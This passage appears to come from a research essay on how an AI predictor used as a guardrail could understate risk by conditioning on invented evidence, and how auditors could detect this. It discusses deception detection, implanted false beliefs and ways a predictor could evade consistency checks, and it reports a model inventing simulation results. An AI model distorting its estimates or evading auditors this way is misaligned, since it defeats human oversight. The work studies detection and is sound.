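To condition correctly, a model must change its answers by the right amount when evidence arrives, as well as keep them consistent with each other. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this with the martingale property. Suppose a model predicts the next observation in a series whose order doesn't matter, then generates imaginary observations from its own predictions, adds them to the prompt, and predicts again. The imaginary observations add no information, so its prediction should stay the same on average.

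This follows from the reflection principle described earlier. In the bridge example, a failed second inspection would imply a 72% chance of a defect. Weighting both possible results by their probabilities gives 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 72% = 30%, the honest answer. A predictor that invented results at random in these proportions would give the honest answer on average, but the one in the example always invents a pass, which distorts its answer.

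Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 yes-or-no outcomes with true rates of 30%, 50% or 70%. When the models generated 25 more outcomes, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, but GPT-4 did not. When they generated 100 more, results fell outside that range more often. In another test, the models were given series of 100 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and generated 50 more. All except GPT-3.5 clearly broke the rule. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also broke it in a test with written patient records.

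So an honest model can drift as if it had seen evidence, just by reading its own output. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination" and suggest that small errors could accumulate over long sequences. If a model has a probability p of departing from correct updating at each step, the probability of at least one departure in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p at 1%, that is 22% for 25 steps and 63% for 100. Long chains of intermediate statements might have the same weakness, whether or not they contain an invented observation.

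These models are several generations old. Filbry and colleagues tested newer ones in an artificial world with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave a prior and all the probabilities needed for an exact update, and they compared each model's posterior with the correct one. Five open-weight models, run without reasoning, diverged substantially from the correct posterior after only a few experiments. They finished by giving the right protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian system did when it chose its own experiments.

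Models that could reason before answering did much better, coming close to the exact posterior on the simple version of the task. They still failed on a harder version with no exact formula, where the right approach was to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a tool for running code it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. These were invented observations, visible in the model's output, though nothing suggests a hidden goal behind them. With access to Python, the model ran the simulation and closely matched the exact system.

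Potash found no sign that longer reasoning on a given question made answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol was more coherent than DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it averaged 400 reasoning tokens per answer and DeepSeek averaged 16,900. This is compatible with Filbry and colleagues' finding, because they switched reasoning on and off, whereas Potash compared different amounts of reasoning in models that all used it. Some reasoning may be enough for simple calculations, and more may help little.

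A predictor that reasons in text can condition more accurately, but a reader may see the invented observation it is trying to hide. If the observation is instead a shift in the network's internal values, a single pass has to carry its effects through to every answer, and models condition poorly without reasoning. As a compromise, the text could start from "the chance of a defect is 2%" and correctly derive everything else. The reader would then see the false figure but no reason for it.

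The position of evidence in the prompt may also matter. Filbry and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models weigh evidence by its position and can respond to its order. An invented sentence might then have a different effect at the start of a context than at the end, although in probability theory the order of evidence makes no difference.

### Does shifting activations act like changing a prior?

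Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. To find the vector, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes that steering changes a model's prior, while examples in the prompt act as evidence.

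They tested this on five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. For each persona, they had 1,000 statements and asked the model whether it would say them. They put up to 128 examples in the prompt, each answered as the persona would answer, and varied the strength of the steering. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is

a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength, b is the model's initial leaning, and N is the number of examples. The constants a and γ set the effects of steering and examples, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, with further tests on models of similar size from the Qwen and Gemma families. Across the five personas, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

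The steering term a × m acts like the fixed internal shift described earlier, which was −3.04 for the invented inspection. The experiments are therefore evidence that such a shift can meet one requirement, which is to move an answer by the same amount in different contexts.

These results don't show that a shift would produce coherent answers about bridges. Bigelow and colleagues measured how often a model's answers fitted a persona, which gives little evidence about whether a lower chance of a defect would carry over to the model's answers about scans, repairs and traffic. Their formula also fits averages rather than single responses. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and the effect stopped being linear when the vector became too strong. Steering had no clear effect in one model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

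The diminishing effect of examples matters too, because it could help preserve the distortion. In the exact calculation, two scan anomalies raise the distorted chance of a defect from 2% to 62%. If anomalies counted like the examples in the formula, with α at an illustrative value of 0.5, it would take four to reach 62%. This departure from exact conditioning would weaken the real evidence but leave the invented evidence at full weight.

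### When a prompt changes what a model believes

If steering changes a prior and a prompt supplies evidence, a false answer may still match what the model believes at the time. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss this problem for researchers who want examples of lying. Researchers commonly find out what a model believes in one context, put it in another, and label any contradiction a lie, but the new context may have changed the belief.

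Smith and colleagues' main example is a prompt telling Google's Gemini that it is Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and the researchers found it very hard to change its answer without strong contrary evidence or prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They also tried prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark that gives models roles such as a secret service agent with something to conceal. After these prompts, telling the model it could stop roleplaying almost always brought back its usual identity. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself, while the MASK prompts mostly produced roleplay. They considered whether Gemini was just following instructions, but thought the weaker effect of "pretend" counted against this.

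The same ambiguity applies to the bridge. Suppose the scaffold secretly adds "a second inspection passed the bridge" to the prompt, and the predictor answers 2%. If the predictor treats the sentence as true, its answer is an honest response to false evidence, and whoever wrote the scaffold is responsible for the deception. If it still represents the honest 30% and reports 2% anyway, its answer is closer to a lie. Removing the sentence and getting 30% would not distinguish these cases, because that shows only what the predictor estimates without the sentence.

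A fixed shift in the activations is harder still to classify. Smith and colleagues distinguish deception that aims to change someone's beliefs from simpler kinds, such as the camouflage of a stick insect. A shift that always lowers the predicted odds of a defect looks more like camouflage, even if a developer or an earlier planning process put it there for a purpose. A detector designed to find an intention to deceive might find none while the predictor answers. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation to see whether the behaviour responds to what the other party believes. A fixed shift would not respond, but a predictor that chose its invented evidence to suit each guardrail might. Training can also implant false beliefs, and how far they spread is a further question.

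### How large a contradiction would stand out?

We can compare badly applied invented evidence with ordinary incoherence on the log-odds scale that Potash used. Suppose the predictor applies the full shift of −3.04 when it reports the chance of a defect and reports the scanner figures honestly, but applies only part of the shift to its overall answer about the scan. The table gives the gap between that answer and the 11.6% that its other answers imply.

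| Share of the shift that reaches the scan answer | Reported chance of an anomaly | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.6% | 0 |
| 90% | 12.2% | 0.05 |
| 75% | 13.3% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 16.8% | 0.43 |
| 0% (the crude distortion) | 34.0% | 1.37 |

A predictor that passed on 90% of the shift would leave a smaller contradiction than the average for the most coherent model Potash tested. At 75%, the contradiction would be typical of the seven models. At 50%, it would be slightly above Haiku's average and well below Haiku's average on the hardest items. So the network doesn't need to condition perfectly, and one contradiction of this size would prove little.

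Many contradictions in the same direction would be stronger evidence. Potash found that persistent gaps mostly varied from item to item, with only a small lean in any one direction. In the table, by contrast, the direct answer is always too high, because it still reflects some of the honest concern about a defect. If this produced a lean of 0.16 across a set of questions, an auditor would need about 50 independent questions for the lean to reach two standard errors in a model with Gemini's variability. Asking each question in many wordings would remove most of the noise and reduce that number to about 11. For GPT-6.1 Sol, about five questions would be enough even with one wording each.

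This calculation assumes that honest answers have no lean, which is too simple. Potash measured an average lean of −0.32 for Gemini on one group of items and +0.22 for Haiku on another. The auditor therefore needs the same network's honest answers to comparable questions.

Comparable questions must also have similar probabilities. Suppose a network pulls every answer towards 50% by the earlier formula, 0.9θ + 0.05. When it answers honestly about the bridge, its direct estimate of the chance of an anomaly would be 35.6%, while its other answers would imply 37.0%, a gap of 0.06 in log-odds. With the distorted figures, the direct estimate would be 15.4% and the implied one 18.9%, a gap of 0.24. That gap is about four times as large, but honest answers about a bridge whose true chance of a defect was 2% would produce the same one. An auditor who compared this bridge only with bridges that had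 a 30% chance of a defect would mistake the effect of a low probability for a sign of dishonesty. Li and colleagues took a similar precaution by comparing Jev and Qwen on pairs to which both gave similar probabilities.

Training for coherence, as the Scientist AI proposal intends, would reduce the contradictions in honest answers, making smaller contradictions easier to detect. But it could also teach the network to apply any internal shift to more of its answers, so that an invented observation would produce smaller contradictions. If both kinds of contradiction shrank at the same rate, the auditor would gain nothing. In Potash's tests, larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. The gap is therefore a useful warning of ordinary mistakes, though it would not reveal an invented inspection that the network applied perfectly.

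## How far does one invented observation shift other answers, and can an auditor see it?

If the network applies an invented inspection perfectly, the predictor's answers don't contradict each other, so an auditor has to compare them with facts from another source. Which facts are useful depends on which answers the invention changes, and by how much.

### The size of the shift

Suppose the predictor moves the chance of a defect, A, from p to q by Jeffrey conditioning. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) writes the result as a weighted average of conditional probabilities that stay the same. For any other claim B, the honest and distorted answers are

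P(B) = p × P(B | A) + (1 − p) × P(B | not-A)

Q(B) = q × P(B | A) + (1 − q) × P(B | not-A)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the shift:

Q(B) − P(B) = (q − p) × [P(B | A) − P(B | not-A)]

The part in square brackets measures how strongly B depends on the defect. For a scan anomaly it is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so the answer shifts by −0.28 × 0.80, or −22.4 percentage points, from 34% to 11.6%. For a traffic restriction it is 0.70, and the answer falls by 19.6 points, from 31% to 11.4%. For a clean scan it is −0.80, so the answer rises from 66% to 88.4%. A claim unrelated to the defect keeps its honest probability.

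A difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so no answer moves more than the 28 points by which the predictor moved the probability of the defect.

This limit applies only within one context. Once the user mentions an anomaly, the honest chance of a defect is 79% and the distorted one is 15.5%, a gap of 64 points. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, give an example with a fire alarm. Somebody reports that people are leaving a building, but there is no smoke. If the prior chance that someone tampered with the alarm rises by 1.6 points, from 2% to 3.6%, the chance of tampering given this evidence rises by 15 points, from 50% to 65%.

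Chan and Darwiche prove that, in any context, changing the probability of one yes-or-no variable cannot change the log-odds of any answer by more than it changes the log-odds of that variable. The bridge example shows why, because the invented inspection multiplies the weight of every world by either 1/15 or 1.4, so it can change the odds of one group of worlds against another by a factor of at most 15 × 1.4 = 21. The limit in log-odds is therefore 3.04, and the scan answer shifts by 1.37. A factor of 21 can move a probability by at most 64 points, from 82% to 18%, so the answer after one anomaly is close to the worst case.

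The largest log-odds change can also measure how far apart two distributions are. *A distance measure for bounding probabilistic belief change* proposes this measure and contrasts it with KL divergence, which averages over worlds. The largest change is 3.04 for the invented inspection and ln(4.6 × 15), or 4.23, for the distortion that raised the scanner's false alarm rate. Any distribution that gives a defect a 2% chance must be at least 3.04 from the original, because it must multiply the probability of some world with a defect by 1/15 or less and that of some world without one by 1.4 or more.

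### Inventions with effects of their own

All these limits assume that A screens off E from B, which means that once we know whether the bridge has a defect, E makes no difference to B. Soft evidence about the defect always meets this condition. A named inspection may not, and the shift then has two more terms:

Q(B) − P(B) = (q − p) × [P(B | A) − P(B | not-A)] + q × [P(B | A, E) − P(B | A)] + (1 − q) × [P(B | not-A, E) − P(B | not-A)]

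The extra terms contain whatever E implies about B apart from the defect. Suppose it is certain that the city carried out a second inspection, but the predictor hasn't seen the result. The city publishes a certificate for 95% of the bridges that pass and for none that fail. The honest chance of a certificate is 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%. With soft evidence it rises to 78%, because sound bridges usually pass. If the predictor assumes a pass, it rises to 95%, a shift of 38 points, and the chance of a pass itself rises by 40 points, from 60% to 100%. Both shifts are larger than the 28-point shift in the probability of the defect.

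The shift is larger if the inspection itself may not have taken place. If the predictor's honest probability that it did is 10%, its probability for "a second inspection passed the bridge" is only 6%, and it has to raise that by 94 points, to 100%.

### Why an auditor needs an outside fact

None of these shifts is suspicious on its own. A well-maintained bridge might really have a 2% chance of a defect, and an honest predictor would give it an 11.6% chance of an anomaly and an 11.4% chance of a traffic restriction. The invented inspection makes the answers about a worrying bridge look like honest answers about a good one, and the consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues used can't distinguish the two.

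An anchored question is one whose true answer or frequency the auditor knows from a source other than the predictor. Suppose a scanning company's records show that 34% of bridges like this one have anomalies. The predictor says 11.6%, which is already a discrepancy. But the auditor can go further and work out what the predictor should have said about the defect. The predictor still reports the honest conditional probabilities, 90% and 10%, and only one chance of a defect is compatible with those and an overall rate of 34%:

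p = (P(B) − P(B | not-A)) / (P(B | A) − P(B | not-A)) = (0.34 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.30

The auditor has recovered the undistorted 30% without examining any bridge for defects. This works because the smallest distortion doesn't change the conditional probabilities, which is also why an engineer can't detect the invented observation by testing the scanner figures.

The recovered answer is less precise when the denominator is small. If the company had scanned only 100 bridges, the 34% would have a standard error of 4.7 points. Dividing by 0.80 gives 5.9 points for the recovered 30%, so the estimate is rough but still far from 2%. A claim that is 50% likely with a defect and 45% likely without one has an honest probability of 46.5% and a distorted one of 45.1%. The denominator is then only 0.05, so an error of one point in the anchor becomes an error of 20 points in the recovered answer, which makes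 this anchor nearly useless.

The phrase "bridges like this one" is a more serious weakness. If the predictor has seen something reassuring in this bridge's maintenance records, 2% could be right for this bridge even though 30% is right for the group. The auditor can reduce the problem by asking the predictor about every bridge in the group and comparing the average answer with the group's rate. The two should match, because real reasons to think some bridges safer than average must be balanced by reasons to think others more dangerous. The auditor will catch a predictor that invents an inspection for every bridge this way, but will probably miss one that invents an inspection for a single bridge, since that barely changes the average.

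### How many cases the auditor needs

An auditor who can wait for outcomes can check the predictor without its conditional probabilities. Suppose the predictor reports a 2% chance of a defect for each of many similar bridges, the honest figure is 30%, and engineers eventually open the bridges up. Each defect they find is 15 times more probable under the honest figure, while each sound bridge is 1.4 times more probable under the reported one. The auditor multiplies by 15 for each defect and divides by 1.4 for each sound bridge to get how strongly the results favor 30% over 2%.

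*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) describes how the log odds increase on average by KL(P ‖ Q) for each independent case. Here KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.577 nats. The auditor needs about ln(b) / KL(P ‖ Q) cases to reach odds of b to 1. For odds of 100 to 1, that is 4.605 / 0.577, or about 8 bridges.

| Question | Honest answer | Reported answer | Nats per case | Cases for odds of 100 to 1 |
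|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 30% | 2% | 0.577 | 8 |
| Scan anomaly | 34% | 11.6% | 0.173 | 27 |
| Claim that barely depends on the defect | 46.5% | 45.1% | 0.0004 | 11,700 |
| Rare defect | 1% | 0.01% | 0.036 | 127 |

The formula is an approximation that ignores how far the last case carries the odds past the target. This hardly mattered in simulations by Polson and colleagues, which tested whether a coin came up heads 50% or 65% of the time. For odds of 100 to 1, the formula predicted 101 tosses, and the average over 200,000 runs was 103.5. Individual runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 66 tosses.

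For the bridges the correction is larger. Calculating the averages directly gives about 10 cases instead of 8 for the common defect, and about 205 instead of 127 for the rare one. In the rare case, one defect multiplies the odds by 100, but each sound bridge before it lowers them by about 1%. Unless the first bridge has the defect, seeing one leaves the auditor just short of 100 to 1. In practice the auditor has to see two defects, or two disasters if the claim is that an AI's action will cause a disaster.

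An auditor could count harmless warning signs instead of disasters, but this works only if the signs seldom occur without the danger. Suppose the honest chance that a bridge has a defect is 1%, the predictor reports 0.01%, and the auditor counts scan anomalies instead of defects. If the scanner gives false alarms on 10% of sound bridges, the chance of an anomaly is 10.8% under the honest estimate and 10.0% under the distorted one, and the auditor needs about 13,500 scans to tell them apart. With a false alarm rate of only 0.1%, the auditor would need about 350.

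If the reported figures are right, the odds against them have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 to 1, even if the auditor recalculates after every bridge and stops when those odds are highest. Statisticians call evidence with this kind of guarantee an e-value. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) develops tests of this kind for forecasters and applies them to weather forecasts.

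The odds of 100 to 1 measure only the strength of the evidence. An auditor who initially gives such a distortion a 1 in 1,000 chance needs evidence of about 100,000 to 1 to reach final odds of 100 to 1, which takes about 20 bridges instead of 8.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor tests the reported 2% against the right alternative. Polson and colleagues show that a wrong alternative slows the growth of evidence by the divergence of the truth from that alternative. If the auditor tests against 10% when the truth is 30%, the expected number of bridges rises only to 11. If the auditor tests against 90%, the evidence increasingly favours the false 2%, because 30% is closer in divergence to 2% than to 90%. It is safer to test several alternatives and average their odds, since an average of e-values is also an e-value. With four equally weighted alternatives, one of them correct, this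 adds at most two or three bridges to the expected total.

Independent cases are harder to get. A hundred questions about one bridge do not count as a hundred cases, because the distortion affects all of them through the same defect. Under soft evidence, P gives each world either 15 times the weight that Q does or 1/1.4 times. No amount of information about the bridge can therefore produce odds above 15 to 1 against the predictor, and if the bridge turns out to be sound, the evidence slightly favours the false answer. If a predictor invents evidence only for one important question, the auditor has at most one case.

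### Patterns across contexts and questions

An auditor with many anchored answers can look at the pattern of the errors as well as their size. If A screens off E from the context, the invented observation multiplies the odds of a defect by the same factor in every context. Chan and Darwiche derive the same result for a change in a prior probability, because the likelihood ratio of the evidence in the context does not depend on the prior. The table shows the effect of the invented inspection in four contexts.

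| Context | Honest chance of a defect | Distorted chance | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scan | 4.5% | 0.2% | −4.3 | −3.04 |
| No scan | 30% | 2% | −28 | −3.04 |
| One anomaly | 79.4% | 15.5% | −63.9 | −3.04 |
| Two independent anomalies | 97.2% | 62.3% | −34.9 | −3.04 |

The changes in percentage points look unrelated to each other, while the changes in log-odds are identical. Medical statisticians already have a standard test that would pick this up. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the formula:

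true log-odds = α + β × predicted log-odds

The analyst fits α and β to the outcomes. A well-calibrated model has α = 0 and β = 1. An α above 0 means the model underestimates risk. *Calibration*, a guide to testing predictive algorithms, explains that a slope β below 1 suggests estimates that are too extreme, meaning too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. The invented inspection would give α = 3.04 and β = 1. Overconfidence would instead give a β below 1, because it pushes high estimates up and low estimates down.

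A named inspection can break this pattern. If the context says that the second inspector passes every bridge, a pass carries no information. A predictor that conditions on that pass would then return to its honest estimate, while one that relies on soft evidence would still subtract 3.04. An auditor might find out which source of reassurance a predictor relies on by varying what the context says about possible sources.

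The shift formula predicts a second pattern, across questions instead of contexts. The auditor takes every anchored question about a group of bridges and plots the predictor's error against the question's dependence on the defect, which the predictor itself reports. After the invented inspection, the errors lie on a straight line:

| Question | Dependence on the defect | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
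| Is there a defect? | 1 | −28 |
| Will the scan show an anomaly? | 0.80 | −22.4 |
| Will the city restrict traffic? | 0.70 | −19.6 |
| Is the unrelated claim true? | 0 | 0 |
| Will the scan be clean? | −0.80 | +22.4 |

The slope of the line is q − p, or −0.28. An auditor with no direct information about defects could estimate the slope from the other four questions and add 28 points to the reported 2%. Independent mistakes would scatter around zero instead. But the auditor has to guess which claim the predictor has shifted, and trying hundreds of claims on a handful of questions will turn up one that seems to fit by chance. To guard against this, the auditor can choose the claim using half of the questions and test it on the other half.

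### Asking about the invented event

A predictor that conditions on a named event must also give that event a probability of 100%. Suppose the auditor asks whether the bridge passed its second inspection. An honest predictor that knows only that an inspection took place gives a probability of 60%, while the distorting one gives 100%. The city can check the answer against its files. If the bridge failed the inspection, the distorting predictor has given a probability of zero to something that happened, and this one answer counts more heavily against it than any number of defects could under soft evidence.

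The predictor might answer 60% to this question alone. But it would presumably still say that a defect is 2% likely after a pass and 72% likely after a fail. From these three answers, the auditor can calculate the honest figure, a 30% chance of a defect, and see that it contradicts the reported 2%. The predictor could also treat the pass as 99% certain, which avoids giving the truth a probability of zero and raises the chance of a defect only to 2.7%. But an answer of 99% would still look odd when the inspection result is missing from the predictor's records.

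It is hard for the auditor to think of the right question, because countless events would make a bridge look safe and the predictor need not mention the one it uses. The auditor could ask the predictor to list the events it is most confident about and compare that list with the data it received, but soft evidence would not add any events to the list.

### Keeping an anchored answer honest

A predictor that expects the auditor to know the anomaly rate might keep that answer at 34% while still reporting a 2% chance of a defect. The iterative proportional fitting procedure, which Pan, Peng and Ding compare with Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence, finds the distribution that meets both targets while departing least from the honest one. It rescales the distribution to meet one target, then the other, and repeats until both hold. Setting the chance of a defect to 2% lowers the chance of an anomaly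 to 11.6%. Raising the chance of an anomaly back to 34% raises the chance of a defect to 5.4%, which then has to be lowered again.

| | Honest | Defect at 2% | Defect at 2% and anomaly at 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an anomaly | 34% | 11.6% | 34% |
| Anomaly if there is a defect | 90% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Anomaly if there is no defect | 10% | 10% | 32.7% |
| Defect if there is an anomaly | 79.4% | 15.5% | 5.7% |
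| KL(Q ‖ P), nats | 0 | 0.276 | 0.464 |

As in the earlier example with the raised false alarm rate, the distortion has moved into the conditional probabilities, so an anomaly now gives almost no warning. The recovery formula also fails because it relies on the honest conditional probabilities. With the distorted ones, it gives (0.34 − 0.327) / (0.975 − 0.327), or 2%, which seems to confirm the false answer. A single anchor that the predictor anticipates can therefore give the auditor unjustified confidence.

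More anchors help, but some help much more than others. The next table shows which defect probabilities remain possible when the predictor's answers must match certain known figures but can otherwise vary freely.

| What the auditor knows | Possible chance of a defect |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–100% |
| Anomaly rate of 34% | 0–100% |
| Anomaly rate, and 90% detection of defects | 0–37.8% |
| Anomaly rate, and 10% false alarms | 26.7–100% |
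| All three | 30% |

Even if the auditor knows how well the scanner detects defects, the predictor can give an answer that is far too low and blame the anomalies on false alarms. Knowing the false alarm rate rules out that explanation. If only 2% of bridges had defects, and the scanner found every one and gave false alarms on 10% of sound bridges, anomalies could occur in at most 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 11.8%, of bridges. The auditor can reject 2% without knowing how well the scanner detects defects. To measure the false alarm rate, the auditor needs some bridges that are certainly sound, such as new ones, and has to assume that the scanner gives false alarms equally often on old ones.

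In principle, the predictor could respond to each new anchor by distorting its answers about another claim. But each anchor rules out some distributions, so the smallest possible divergence from the honest distribution can rise but never fall. In this example it rose from 0.276 to 0.464 nats with one anchor, and adding the false alarm rate then made the target impossible to reach. The predictor can still claim that this bridge is an exception to all the group figures, which anchors about other bridges can't refute.

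### Does a shift show intent?

All of these patterns can arise without deception. Suppose cities seal the records of most defective bridges while they sue the builders. The training data then include every sound bridge but only 1 in 21 of the defective ones, and nothing in them mentions the sealing. An honest predictor trained on these records will divide the odds of a defect by 21 in every context. It will report 2%, 11.6% and 11.4%, as if it had invented the second inspection. The recovery formula, the constant shift in log-odds and the straight line of errors will also look the same. In effect, the predictor has conditioned on "the record of this bridge remained open", which was true of every bridge in its training data but is not known to be true of the new one.

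Real models show shifts of this form. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a model that estimates the risk of cancer in patients with iron deficiency anaemia. Among 474 patients in Sheffield, the model predicted an average risk of 5.5%, but 7.6% had cancer. The fitted slope was 0.96 and the intercept 0.35, which is close to the constant shift in log-odds that conditioning on mildly reassuring evidence about every Sheffield patient would produce. The estimates are imprecise because only 36 patients had cancer, with 95% intervals of 0.5 to 1.42 for the slope and 0.01 to 0.70 for the intercept. In Oxford, the same model slightly overestimated the risk. These results give no reason to infer a hidden goal, and a difference between the two groups of patients could explain them.

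So the objection is correct about any single snapshot of a predictor's errors. An auditor who detects a shift can tell that the answers are wrong, and roughly how wrong, but not why. Training can make the cause even harder to identify. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to assess loan applications, using data that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. It could have done so as part of a plan to conceal the bias, or out of learned habit. Smith and colleagues would expect a habit, given how narrow the training was, but they say that only further investigation could settle it.

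An auditor could use the earlier test of whether the behaviour responds to a change in the situation, such as a change in the guardrail's threshold. Suppose the context states that the guardrail blocks actions with more than a 5% chance of harm in some trials and more than a 1% chance in others, chosen at random. A randomly chosen threshold is no evidence about the bridge, so the answer should stay the same, and the auditor needs no anchor to check this. Selective records would shift the log-odds by −3.04 in both cases. A predictor that adjusted its answer to fall just under the threshold would shift them by about −2.1 in the first case and −3.7 in the second. But a predictor that always uses the same invented inspection would pass this test, and so would one that detected it.

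An auditor could also examine which questions the errors affect. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that intention is hard to establish, but say it has a "statistically recognizable behavioral signature": it reliably produces outcomes that behaviour not aimed at them would almost never reach. Suppose the predictor underestimates the danger for 10 bridges out of 100, exactly the 10 on a route that some harmful plan requires. If the errors fell at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 17 trillion. But errors from biased data don't fall at random. For example, one contractor may have built all 10 bridges and lost the paperwork. The auditor also has to identify the route before looking at the errors, because some story can always be found to link any 10 of the 100 bridges.

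For a guardrail, the size of the error matters more than its cause, since an estimate of 2% lets through the same dangerous action whether or not anyone intended the error. The auditor can correct a constant shift by adding 3.04 to the predictor's log-odds, which turns 2% back into 30%. If a gap in the records caused the shift, the correction should keep working for as long as the gap stays the same. A predictor that adapted to this correction would have to report about 0.25% to get an action past a 5% threshold. Missing records would not easily explain a shift that grew in this way after each correction.

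## When language models are given false beliefs, how far do the beliefs spread?

The shift formula gives how far each linked answer should move if a predictor applies one invented observation consistently. Researchers have come close to testing this by training language models to treat a false claim as true and then asking them about related matters. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts. Wang, Griffin and colleagues leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense.

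### Editing one fact at a time

Knowledge editing changes a fact that a trained model holds, such as a person's nationality. If an edit makes the model say that an American is British, the model should also change its answer about which passport that person carries. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) named these further changes "ripple effects" and introduced a test set, RippleEdits, to measure them. The leading editing methods often failed to update the linked facts, and simply stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

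*RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models did worst on questions that combined two facts, and that in tests with up to four steps, performance fell as the number of steps increased. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical generalization, in which a model must combine the edited fact with what it already knows, as the hardest category.

Edits can also change answers that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that edits spread mainly through correlations in a network's internal representations. If so, an invented bridge inspection would affect the wrong answers. A network may represent two neighbouring bridges in much the same way, so an invented pass for one could change its answers about the other, even though the pass is not evidence that the other is safe. It may represent next year's steel orders quite differently,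 so its answers about them could stay the same when they should change.

An edited model that leaves linked facts alone resembles the crude distortion of the bridge figures.

### Training on invented documents

Wang and colleagues used a different method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF). They started with a detailed description of a world in which a false fact is true. They then had a language model write documents set in that world, and trained the target model on them as if they were ordinary text. They tested 12 false facts, mainly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with about 40,000 documents for each. For example, one set of documents described gravity as following an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance divides the force by eight instead of four. Haiku then used this law to solve a physics problem.

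In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) extended this work to 24 false facts, each in a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B. They compared SDF with a persuasive system prompt, chosen from 20 candidates, and with AlphaEdit, a method that edits a network's weights directly. They asked questions that didn't mention the false fact but whose answers depended on it. After implanting the claim that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on how quickly ovens wear out, which depends on how hot they run.

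Both SDF and prompting changed the answers to these questions for most facts. Some effects extended to distantly related questions. For example, a model given a false belief in cubic gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit often changed one aspect or consequence of a fact without changing the rest.

The variety of the documents explains much of SDF's success. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. More variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased the belief's spread to linked questions. The description of the imagined world also specifies some consequences, such as whether cubic gravity would change the length of a year. So part of the spread comes from training on the consequences themselves. A predictor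 that invented a bridge inspection would have no such documents and would have to infer the consequences from what it had already learned about bridges.

A very small change to the network can implant a false belief. Slocum and colleagues restricted training to rank-1 adapters, which can adjust each weight matrix they modify along only one direction. Belief was weak after one pass through the training documents but strong after ten. This result makes it more plausible that a fixed internal shift could encode an invented observation, although adapters can act in several parts of a network.

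None of these tests measured whether the linked answers moved by the right amount. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. Suppose they implanted the belief that the inspection was passed, and the model then gave a 20% chance of a scan anomaly. A judge might count that as consistent with a pass, because it is well below the honest 34%. But the coherent answer is 11.6%, and 20% would contradict the model's other answers. The experiments show that a false belief can move linked answers in the right direction, but they don't show that those answers fit a single probability distribution.

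A response from a later experiment shows that contradictions can survive. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained models to treat a statement in a marked part of the prompt as something they already knew. One model accepted that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user objected that Apple's own history page gave California in 1976, the model blamed the confusion on a rebranding in 2006, but also said that a designer had created Apple's logo in 1977, 18 years before the supposed founding. The judge counted this response as belief in the false fact.

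### Plausible facts held up best

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether models kept the implanted beliefs when challenged. They told the models that their recent training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. They also asked models to find the errors in a text that stated the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Models usually kept beliefs implanted by SDF, depending on the kind of fact, but often gave up beliefs that came only from a prompt.

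| Kind of false fact | Example | Use in linked questions after SDF | Under challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Frequent, but often no surprise to the untrained model either | Usually held |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Frequent | Usually held |
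| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Frequent | Usually held |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less frequent | Often collapsed |

The results for events after the model's training cutoff are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers chose surprising real events, so the model often gave the false version a higher probability even without being trained on it.

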